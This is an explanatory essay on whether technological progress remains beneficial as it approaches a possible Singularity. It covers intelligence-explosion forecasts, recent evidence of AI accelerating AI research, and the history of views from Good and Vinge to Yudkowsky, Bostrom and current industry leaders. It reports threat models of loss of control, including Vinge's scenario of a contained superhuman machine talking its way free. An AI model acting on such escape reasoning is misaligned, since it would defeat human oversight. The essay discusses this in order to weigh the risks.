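# Does technological progress remain good as it approaches the Singularity?

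## What the question asks

Technological progress is growth in what people can do with tools and knowledge. The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which self-improving machines push technological change beyond human prediction and control. Most accounts of it involve superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many people judge technological progress to be good because it has improved health, food and comfort, and they extend that judgement to future progress.

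Technology has mostly helped people so far, but the next step might either help them enormously or end humanity. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that very fast AI progress could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but that losing control of the same systems could lead, at the extreme, to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Some people inside the industry share this worry. The paper's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable systems, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to found modern machine learning.

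### Capability and improvement

"Progress" can mean greater capability or better lives, and people who say that progress is good tend to shift between the two. In the first sense, a society that can read a virus's genome in a day has advanced on one that needs a year, whatever it does with the result. In the second sense, "progress is good" is true by definition, because a technology that ruins lives does not count as progress. The claim then cannot help anyone decide whether to build a machine, since nobody knows beforehand whether the machine will make lives better.

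Taken as a statement about capability, the same sentence means that when people can do more, their lives tend to go better. This claim about cause and effect could be false, so evidence can bear on it. The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam defends roughly this version in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky. Naam says that new technologies have made lives better but have often brought problems too. His example is cheap gene sequencing, which people fear will help terrorists design pathogens but which also lets doctors in the field identify a new virus quickly. On balance he is very optimistic, and he points to falling poverty and to self-driving cars, which might prevent many of the more than one million road deaths each year.

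The generalisation that technological progress is good can have exceptions and still be good enough to live by, provided that people survive them. The order in which capabilities arrive also matters, so some writers favour differential progress, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. They can still think that growing capability has been good on the whole.

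### Three meanings of the Singularity

The twentieth-century writers who first described the Singularity meant different things by it, and the word now covers at least three ideas.

One is steady acceleration: technology improves at an ever faster rate, with no break in the curve. Recent AI progress fits this description fairly well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. This kind of acceleration can continue for years without any loss of human control.

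Another meaning of "the Singularity" is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Dvorsky takes the image from black holes, where no light from beyond the event horizon reaches an observer. In his account, society has a similar blind spot because people cannot grasp what greater-than-human intelligence would do, and so cannot forecast past its arrival. This definition describes a limit on human knowledge, so it is compatible with almost any future.

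An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, each generation faster than the last. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good and spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which the first AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and hardware, without any program rewriting its own code, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

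Definitions of the explosion vary in strictness. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for a milder condition, in which AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up even if the supply of human researchers and computing hardware stops growing. Naam objects to the word "Singularity" because it implies infinity, and he says a machine twice as clever as a human cannot thereby make itself infinitely clever. He is surely right, but his objection doesn't apply to the milder definitions. Ten years of progress in six months would be finite, and still far more than any legislature or safety team has ever had to absorb in that time.

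Steady acceleration only slightly weakens the judgement that progress is good, because people can still see what a technology does and then fix it or give it up, although they have less time to do so. The prediction horizon weakens it more, because an inference from the past requires the future to resemble the past in the ways that matter, and nobody can say whether it does beyond the horizon. But this ignorance is not itself evidence of harm, since an unforeseeable future might be very good.

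The intelligence explosion is the meaning of "Singularity" that directly challenges the judgement that technological progress is good, because it gives a reason why the past record might not continue. In the past, people built new technologies, tested them and withdrew those that failed. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the AI research themselves, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find faults. If the resulting systems are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with human flourishing, the kind of correction that fixed earlier mistakes might never happen.

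### What "loss of humanity" covers

Four outcomes go by this name. Extinction is the death of every human being. Replacement means machines take over the place humans held in the world. Loss of control, or disempowerment, leaves humans alive but no longer deciding how their world is run. Loss of human character means people or their descendants change so much that they lose what was distinctive about human life.

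The term existential risk can apply to more than one of these outcomes. It covers any risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of what humanity could become, so it would normally include irreversible disempowerment but not temporary disempowerment. The distinctions matter because an argument that works for one outcome can fail for another. For example, someone might accept machine successors but still think extinction without successors would be a catastrophe. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes here for himself, is hopeful about using AI to improve AI, but says in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that no amount of technological progress is worth giving up practical human control.

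### A small gamble

Expected value is the standard way to compare choices whose results are uncertain. It is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remaining lives of everyone now alive are worth 100 units. A new technology would raise this to 150 if it goes well and cut it to 0 if it kills everyone, and the chance of the bad outcome is 10%. Going ahead then has an expected value of 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 0 = 135, compared with 100 for not going ahead. It has the higher expected value as long as the chance of disaster is below one in three.

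The figure of 150 depends on an assumption about how much wealth can improve well-being. If utility is bounded, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. If that ceiling is 150, even a technology that made everyone a thousand times richer would not justify a risk above one in three.

So far the sum has included only people already alive. This follows the person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, whoever they turn out to be. Suppose later generations are worth 1,500 units and will develop the technology safely if everyone now alive forgoes it. Waiting is then worth 100 + 1,500 = 1,600 units, while going ahead is worth 0.9 × (150 + 1,500) = 1,485. The highest acceptable risk drops from 33% to about 3%.

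Counting future people explains only part of the drop. Much of it depends on the assumption that they will get the benefits even if we wait. If waiting meant that nobody ever got them, so that later generations were worth only 1,000 units without the gamble and 1,500 with it, every quantity would grow in the same proportion and the limit would return to one in three. Much of the disagreement about the Singularity is about what waiting would achieve.

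A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less than present ones. At 1% a year, a benefit a century from now counts for 37% as much as the same benefit today. If all 1,500 units in the patient-successors example came exactly a century from now, they would count for about 555, and the acceptable risk would rise from 3% to 7%.

A hazard rate is the chance per year of dying, or of humanity ending, given survival so far. If humanity faces a hazard of 1% a year from other causes, its chance of lasting the century is 0.99 to the power of 100, which is again 37%. This has the same effect on the sum as the discount rate, but because there may be nobody left to enjoy the benefit. A high hazard from other causes therefore weakens the case for patience. AI could also change the hazard rates themselves, since better medicine could lower each person's chance of dying while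 uncontrolled machines could raise everyone's.

### How near it is

AI systems now do a large part of the work of building AI systems. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote only a few per cent of the code the company approved in January 2025, but more than 80% by May 2026. The share of research and development work that its systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues add that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI systems will be carrying out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

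Better AI adds to the effective research workforce, but the easy discoveries go first, so whether progress explodes depends on which effect is stronger. Chan and colleagues measure this balance with r, the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 but fades when r is below 1, even after full automation. Historical data on three subfields of AI yield central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the underlying parameters, Chan and colleagues find that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second would take 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, about 17 months in, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

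The calculation is fragile because it assumes that machines already do all the research and that computing power and data don't run short, and because the 90% intervals for r extend below 1 in two of the three subfields. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are likely approaching it.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how far away the threshold is. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and ask how much one extra point must add to research productivity before progress sustains its own acceleration. This happens when the product of three factors exceeds 1. They estimate the return to research at about 1 and the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5. The third factor, the gain in research effort per index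 point, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The paper estimates the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9% a point. The engineers' figure is very likely too high, according to the paper, which would make the true value lower still. On these numbers, AI speeds up AI research, but the feedback loop would die out if the number of researchers and the amount of hardware stopped growing. The paper describes the calibration as very rough and the gain per point as probably rising.

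Newer evidence suggests that AI is speeding up its own development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI assistance, tentatively about 80%.

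According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

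Self-sustaining acceleration requires the speed to keep rising without more people or hardware, so reaching twice the old speed is not enough. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. Cunningham and colleagues' arithmetic implies that a doubling of research effort would pass the 15% test if the two models were less than about five index points apart. But these are informal self-reports, and human labour is only one ingredient of research, so the comparison indicates little beyond the direction of change.

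In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Before METR's findings, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of it happening in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

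Naam doubts the forecasts and, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the systems manage far shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply, and that this gap widened between June and October 2026. Naam and METR could both be right, because his critique uses little if any Anthropic data and METR's result concerns well-specified tasks.

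Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI accelerates in narrow capabilities where a machine can check its own answers, such as coding, mathematics and tuning algorithms, but lags in messier work. They think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in all capabilities. Medicine is part of the messier work, since biology may have to rely on slow and costly real-world experiments. An explosion in the narrow capabilities could therefore weaken human control over AI well before it led to any cures.

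## How the Singularity came to be welcomed and feared

The forecast that machines will one day improve themselves is much the same as it was in the 1960s, but opinion on whether this would be good has changed a good deal. One of the best-known writers on the subject has reversed position.

The earliest statement of the idea came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to design early electronic computers. In a 1958 tribute, a year after von Neumann's death, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster. Von Neumann thought these changes seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live as they had before. The remark is neutral, since it could describe either extinction or a change for the better. Vinge (1993), who quotes it in *The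 Coming Technological Singularity*, thinks von Neumann was thinking of ordinary progress rather than superhuman minds.

In 1965 I. J. Good, who originated the idea of an intelligence explosion, described a machine that far surpassed the cleverest human at every intellectual task, including designing machines. He wrote that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is harder to meet than it seems, because people would rely on the machine to tell them how to control it, but could trust its advice only if it were already docile.

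### Vinge on whether people could survive it

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of a machine more intelligent than people. He argued that such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he asked whether people could prevent it and, if not, whether they could survive it.

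Vinge didn't think people could prevent the Singularity. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also didn't think people could contain an intelligent machine. If it had a mind like a human one but ran a million times faster, an hour for its guards would be about 114 years for the machine, ample time to think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. Its builders could give it strict rules, but Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and that competition would therefore favour more dangerous models.

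He had hoped that enhancing human minds would be safer than building artificial ones, but he came to doubt this too. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhanced individuals would form a rather sinister elite. Humans have also evolved a tendency to see competition as deadly, which a creature built from scratch might lack.

Vinge considered physical extinction possible and perhaps not the scariest outcome. Even his best case, in which humans become their own successors and live as long as they like, troubled him. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop, while one that did grow might feel little kinship with the person it once was. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil".

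Vinge may be right that present-day ethics cannot be used to judge a world of minds that copy and merge themselves. But people have to decide beforehand whether to build the machines, using the values they have now, and by those values extinction is clearly bad. Vinge admitted that, despite his technological optimism, he would sometimes rather view the Singularity from a thousand years away than from twenty.

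### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Vinge's writing persuaded Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of stopping AI development, to pursue the Singularity. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky recalls borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from the library, reading that history would reach a point "where extrapolation breaks down", and deciding on the spot how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, aged 17, he published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it in a post headed *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), where he offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

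The essay presented the Singularity as a cure for the world's ills, including hunger. Its exact wording in 1996 is uncertain because Yudkowsky kept revising it. One commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version earlier than 2000, and a catalogue dates *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* to May 2001.

In the opening lines, reproduced in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), Yudkowsky assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work. Once machines as clever as humans do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. Yudkowsky's numbers put the Singularity in 2021, and he added that he would like to bring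 it about sooner.

He expected a Singularity because of this sum, but his reason for wanting one was an argument about minds, which he set out in December 1996 in a post titled *Re: Singularity-worship*. People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. For example, someone might cross a room to get a tissue, and want the tissue to stop an itch. Asking whether a goal is justified is useful, because there might be a closer tissue within reach.

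Yudkowsky argued that a far more intelligent mind would automatically question all its goals and look for one that justifies itself, which he called the Meaning of Life. He saw good reason to think such a goal would hold for every mind, so if human lives have any objective meaning, the machine would know it. He concluded that superintelligences would be ethical and wouldn't kill people off. He even warned against building in rules like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, because they might backfire.

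This argument has two weak points, both evident in the post. The conclusion follows only if the newly found meaning can override the goals already built into the machine, and Yudkowsky left open how far it could. There must also be an objective meaning to find. If there were none, he wrote, then ethically speaking he didn't care if people "get ground up for spare atoms". Few people who want the Singularity in order to feed the hungry would accept that.

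Another member of the list, Anders Sandberg, warned that believing in the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky replied that the Singularity made present efforts more worthwhile. In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (1997), he described then meeting a professor who was breeding more efficient chickens. The professor had liked Yudkowsky's essay and wondered whether to retire, since the Singularity would make all his work obsolete.

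In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described the technologies and efforts that would lead to the Singularity. *The Singularitarian Principles*, from the same year, mentions a weaker kind of Singularity, in which enormously faster economic progress eliminates poverty and hunger. He thought people who expected only this should act in much the same way as people who expected something far stranger.

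In 1996, Yudkowsky expected a superhuman machine to work out good aims for itself and advised its makers not to interfere. Within eight months of founding the institute, he had begun to doubt that high intelligence would automatically bring benevolence. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) separates the question of how to create a superhuman mind from whether it would benefit the world, and looks for design features that would make it benevolent.

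He later explained the error by distinguishing knowing from caring. A superintelligence would know what its makers wanted it to do, but that knowledge would not by itself make it want to do it. For example, evolution shaped people to leave as many surviving children as possible, and many people today understand this, yet hardly anyone organises their life around it. The analogy shows only that a mind can understand what it was shaped to do without making that its goal, and leaves open how often this would happen with machines. But one clear case is enough to refute the 1996 assumption that understanding would be sufficient.

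Yudkowsky never stopped predicting an intelligence explosion, but he came to fear it, because a fast feedback loop would leave little time to correct a machine's aims. He revisited his early mistakes in a series of essays about his coming of age, including *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). His institute's purpose also changed. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

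People on this side of the argument remained hopeful. *Engineering Utopia*, a chapter of a 2012 online book, warns that the laws of physics don't prevent humanity from failing miserably and dying, but adds that they also allow a real utopia.

### Kurzweil and Joy

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to popularize the idea of the Singularity. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argues that technological change is exponential, with measures such as computing power multiplying by a constant factor each year, while most people expect progress to be linear. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the Singularity would happen around 2045, and he kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

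An exponential curve shows how fast capability grows, but not whether that growth is welcome. Kurzweil is optimistic because he also believes that people will merge with their machines and so become nearly immortal. On this view, nobody is left behind, because the superhuman minds will be the descendants, or even the later selves, of people alive now.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a friendly but sceptical reply in *The Singularity Is Far*. He preferred to work on easier problems first, and expected any Singularity to suffer from "frequent outages and terrible customer service".

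The same vision of merging with machines alarmed Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, and Joy felt sure it understated the dangers. He took his worries to the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

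Joy thought the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably, and he expected genetic engineering to yield treatments for most diseases. But he came to fear the coming technologies because they differed from those of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and protected information, so few could build them. Joy believed that engineered organisms, molecule-sized machines and robots would require only knowledge, so small groups or even individuals could use them to cause mass destruction. These technologies could also copy themselves, so while a bomb explodes only once, "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control".

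He also took seriously a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, even though one of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of his. Kaczynski described a world in which people hand decisions to machines one at a time because the machines decide better. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to run, and switching off the machines would amount to suicide. This could happen without anyone choosing foolishly or any machine seizing power, so the scenario does not depend on the question about machine aims that changed Yudkowsky's mind.

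Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which meant no longer developing the most dangerous technologies and, where necessary, no longer pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He wanted scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics as a way to verify that others had stopped.

Joy's critics disagreed with him on different grounds. The philosopher Max More, a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, replied in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that Joy had joined the "theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who have attacked the pursuit of knowledge for centuries. More also denied that people lose their humanity by choosing to enhance themselves. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled because somebody might misuse the same techniques. John Seely Brown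 and Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision because he had left out how societies respond to new technology. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that bans on advanced AI would fail because research is easy to hide, and that governments should instead speed up the safer kinds, a form of differential progress.

More's historical comparison is the weakest of these replies, because knowledge that lets one person kill millions is dangerous no matter who points it out. Kurzweil raises a real drawback, but Joy had already conceded the medical benefits, so they differed over the size of the danger. McGinnis has the most damaging objection, which he could make even if he fully agreed with Joy about the danger. The United States lost little commercially by giving up biological weapons, but giving up the technologies on Joy's list would mean forgoing enormous profits as well as cures.

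### Bostrom's two emphases

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most influential academic case for caution in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote at the end of the book that, at least from an impersonal and secular perspective, humanity's principal moral priority is to reduce existential risk and reach a future that makes good use of its "cosmic endowment".

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes the person-affecting view, judging the choice by how it affects people now alive. They will all die anyway without a drastic advance in medicine, so the paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On many of its assumptions, even a high chance of catastrophe is worth accepting.

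Readers wondered about the contrast. Bostrom need not have changed his mind about the danger or the ethics, since he stated in 2014 which perspective he was using and examines another in 2026. But a reader who takes only the conclusions will see him urging patience for the sake of the future in 2014 and fairly quick action for the sake of the living in 2026.

### The camps since 2023

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 turned an argument among enthusiasts into one about companies and laws. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued for speed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He presents technology as the main source of growth and well-being. He says that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls those deaths a form of murder. A loose online movement called "effective accelerationism" holds similar views.

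Andreessen is right that delay can cause deaths, but by the same reasoning, anyone who hurries a technology that kills people is also responsible for those deaths. His argument supports speeding up AI only if AI will save more lives than it endangers, which his opponents deny.

Other optimists point to failed prophecies. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted vast famines. World population doubled, but agricultural efficiency tripled and the famines never came. The comparison is a fair warning against fatalism, but it is weak evidence about AI, because the reasons Ehrlich was wrong about farming have no obvious bearing on whether a machine would share human aims.

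In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggests that the take-off has already begun and feels undramatic because people quickly treat each new wonder as routine. He hopes for abundant intelligence and energy, and he wants developers to solve the problem of alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His point about people adjusting to gradual change is much the same as Hillis's answer to Joy. Gradual change gives people a chance to notice mistakes, but it doesn't help with Kaczynski's scenario, in which each step is gradual and sensible.

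Mint's *OpenAI warns of catastrophic risk amid exponential AI development* describes a November 2025 post in which OpenAI foresaw both "widely distributed abundance" and "potentially catastrophic" risks. According to *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025), the company thought that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. It also recommended studying whether to slow development as systems approach the ability to improve themselves. OpenAI's position thus repeats Good's condition, except that OpenAI expects humans to find the method of control before they deploy the machine.

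Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares don't believe that anyone knows such a method. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, argues that engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their aims line by line. Training rewards behaviour that looks right, which is compatible with many aims that people would hate. A superintelligence pursuing one of those aims would have uses for the matter and energy that keep humans alive. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should stop the race to build one by international agreement. Their argument extends Yudkowsky's correction to his own teenage essay, but that correction alone doesn't justify their confidence that everyone would die.

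The latest notable warning came from Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's Superintelligence Labs, in an essay published on 22 November 2026. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's Claude system to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reports that the work has passed several computer checks and that independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid, but Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, describes it as still under scrutiny.

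Wang reasons that a system able to help prove this theorem is intelligent enough and lacks only know-how, "plumbing" and experiments. He argues that AI research is far less intellectually demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, so models will eventually automate it and improve themselves. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying it is hard to imagine humans keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, or of a machine a thousand times more capable than they are. He rejects a "handover" of society to AI and wants technology that gives all humans more agency.

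His argument is weakest in the step from mathematics to nearly every field, because slow experiments may be a larger obstacle than they appear in Wang's list. This objection doesn't affect his point about control, which depends only on the automation of AI research.

Wang also attacks what he calls lazy thinking in his industry: the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left. He disagrees here with Vinge, who also doubted that superintelligence could be controlled but thought competition would defeat any attempt to stop its development. Wang wrote in a follow-up post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), that "this path is not inevitable". He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had asked all laboratories to spend most of their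 computing power on customers rather than self-improvement.

Each of these camps has institutions and interests behind it. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and OpenAI needs investors and customers who believe in its products. MIRI is a charity whose donors give because they think AI is dangerous. A rule that steered computing power towards customers would suit Meta, which already has billions of them. These interests are good reasons to check a claim, especially one about private data or a company's own precautions, but they don't show that the claim is false. The strength of the arguments about machine aims and human control doesn't depend on who makes them.

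Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a better criticism of Wang, by the statistician Will Fithian. He broadly agrees with Wang's essay but notes that Wang never commits Meta to slowing down, never asks the government to step in, and gives no hint of what the alternative to the "default path" would be.

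## Whether the past record of progress carries over

Most people who expect the next big technology to be good expect it because the earlier ones were. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For two centuries technology has grown more powerful and lives have improved, largely because of it.
2. People who predicted that technology or growth would end in disaster have so far been wrong.
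3. The next step resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter.
4. So the next step will probably be good.

The evidence for the first premise is very strong. In 1800 a newborn could expect to live about 30 years, and roughly four in ten children died before age five. The United Nations now puts life expectancy at about 73 years, and fewer than 4% of children die before five. Around 1820 about three quarters of people lived in extreme poverty, while about one in ten does now on the World Bank's current measure. The older figures are rough reconstructions, but no plausible error would reverse the trend. Technology wasn't the only cause, since governments also had to pay for vaccines and clean water. Even Bostrom (2019), whose paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is mostly about how technology could destroy civilisation, calls technology's effect so far "overwhelmingly positive".

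The second premise is true of famous prophecies such as Paul Ehrlich's famines, but experts have also been wrong in the other direction. Their failures are a reason to distrust all forecasts, including reassuring ones. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, as the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* He was wrong because the bomb depended on physics that nobody had suspected a few decades earlier.

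The argument then depends on the third premise, where "the next step" could mean one more invention or many. Suppose humanity has made N inventions without destroying itself, each invention carries the same unknown chance of doing so, and every value of that chance seems equally likely at the outset. The probability that the next invention is safe is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is almost 1, but the probability that the next N inventions are all safe is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), or about one half. The starting assumption overstates the risk, since few inventions could plausibly kill everyone. Still, a record of N safe inventions supports much more confidence about the next one than about the next N, and an intelligence explosion might produce N more within a few years.

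### What survivors can observe

There is another problem with a record that contains no extinctions: nobody could be around to observe any other kind.

In a thought experiment, the people of 2,000 planets began to industrialise two centuries ago. Technology is safe on half of the planets and carries a 50% chance of extinction each century on the other half. Today 1,000 safe planets and 250 dangerous ones still have people on them. All of these people look back on a history without extinction, but those on the 250 dangerous planets are wrong if they conclude that they are safe.

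Philosophers disagree about how much survival should reassure someone who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on. One method is to count the surviving planets. Four fifths of them are safe, so survival raises the probability of living on a safe planet from 50% to 80%, and the risk for the coming century is 10%. Another method takes into account that nobody can find themselves on a planet where everyone is dead. On this view, people were bound to observe survival, so it is no evidence about which kind of planet they live on, and the risk for the coming century is 25%. Both estimates are well above the near-zero risk that many people infer from a clean record.

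This problem affects only disasters that leave no observers. A catastrophe that killed a sixth of humanity would be in the historical record, so the absence of one in recent centuries is evidence that such catastrophes are rare. Near misses can be observed too. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026), a single person chose to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange on at least two occasions, Stanislav Petrov on one and Vasili Arkhipov on the other. Scholars dispute how much luck the world needed to survive the Cold War, but counting only the wars that happened underestimates the danger.

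### The bound on natural extinction

Humanity has a far longer record with natural hazards. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used that record to estimate the total risk of human extinction from natural causes, including asteroids and supervolcanoes. They based their estimate on how long humans have already survived, because adding up the known hazards would miss the unknown ones.

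If the hazard rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers this second limit to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three limits correspond to extinction risks of about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

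The planets problem applies here too, because a species has to survive long enough to develop science before it can make this calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore modelled the arrival of scientific observers in four ways. In the simplest model, observers arrive through a single chance event that is equally likely every year. Even if that event would normally take billions of years, the strictest limit rises by only about a fifth, from 6.9 to 8.3 in 100,000. If the extinction rate were high, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually early, so they would look back on a shorter history than humans do.

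This defence fails if science always takes the same long time to develop, because every observer would then see a long history however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible, because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Art is a long way from science, but the gap suggests that the timetable was not fixed. The fossils of other species also fit the limits, and the survival of those species had little to do with whether humans became scientists. *Homo erectus*, for example, lasted more than 1.7 million years.

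The limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history, which excludes nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. Man-made risks have no long record, so the paper offers a rough comparison. President Kennedy thought the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of ending in nuclear war. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his lower figure implies an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the most cautious limit on all natural risks combined.

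The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and 1962 was an unusual year. If such a crisis happened once a century, the average risk from it would be 1 in 300,000 a year, which is below the most cautious limit but about three times the tightest one. So the survival record alone doesn't show that most of the risk is now man-made. That conclusion also depends on a judgement about nuclear war and newer dangers, though not an extreme one.

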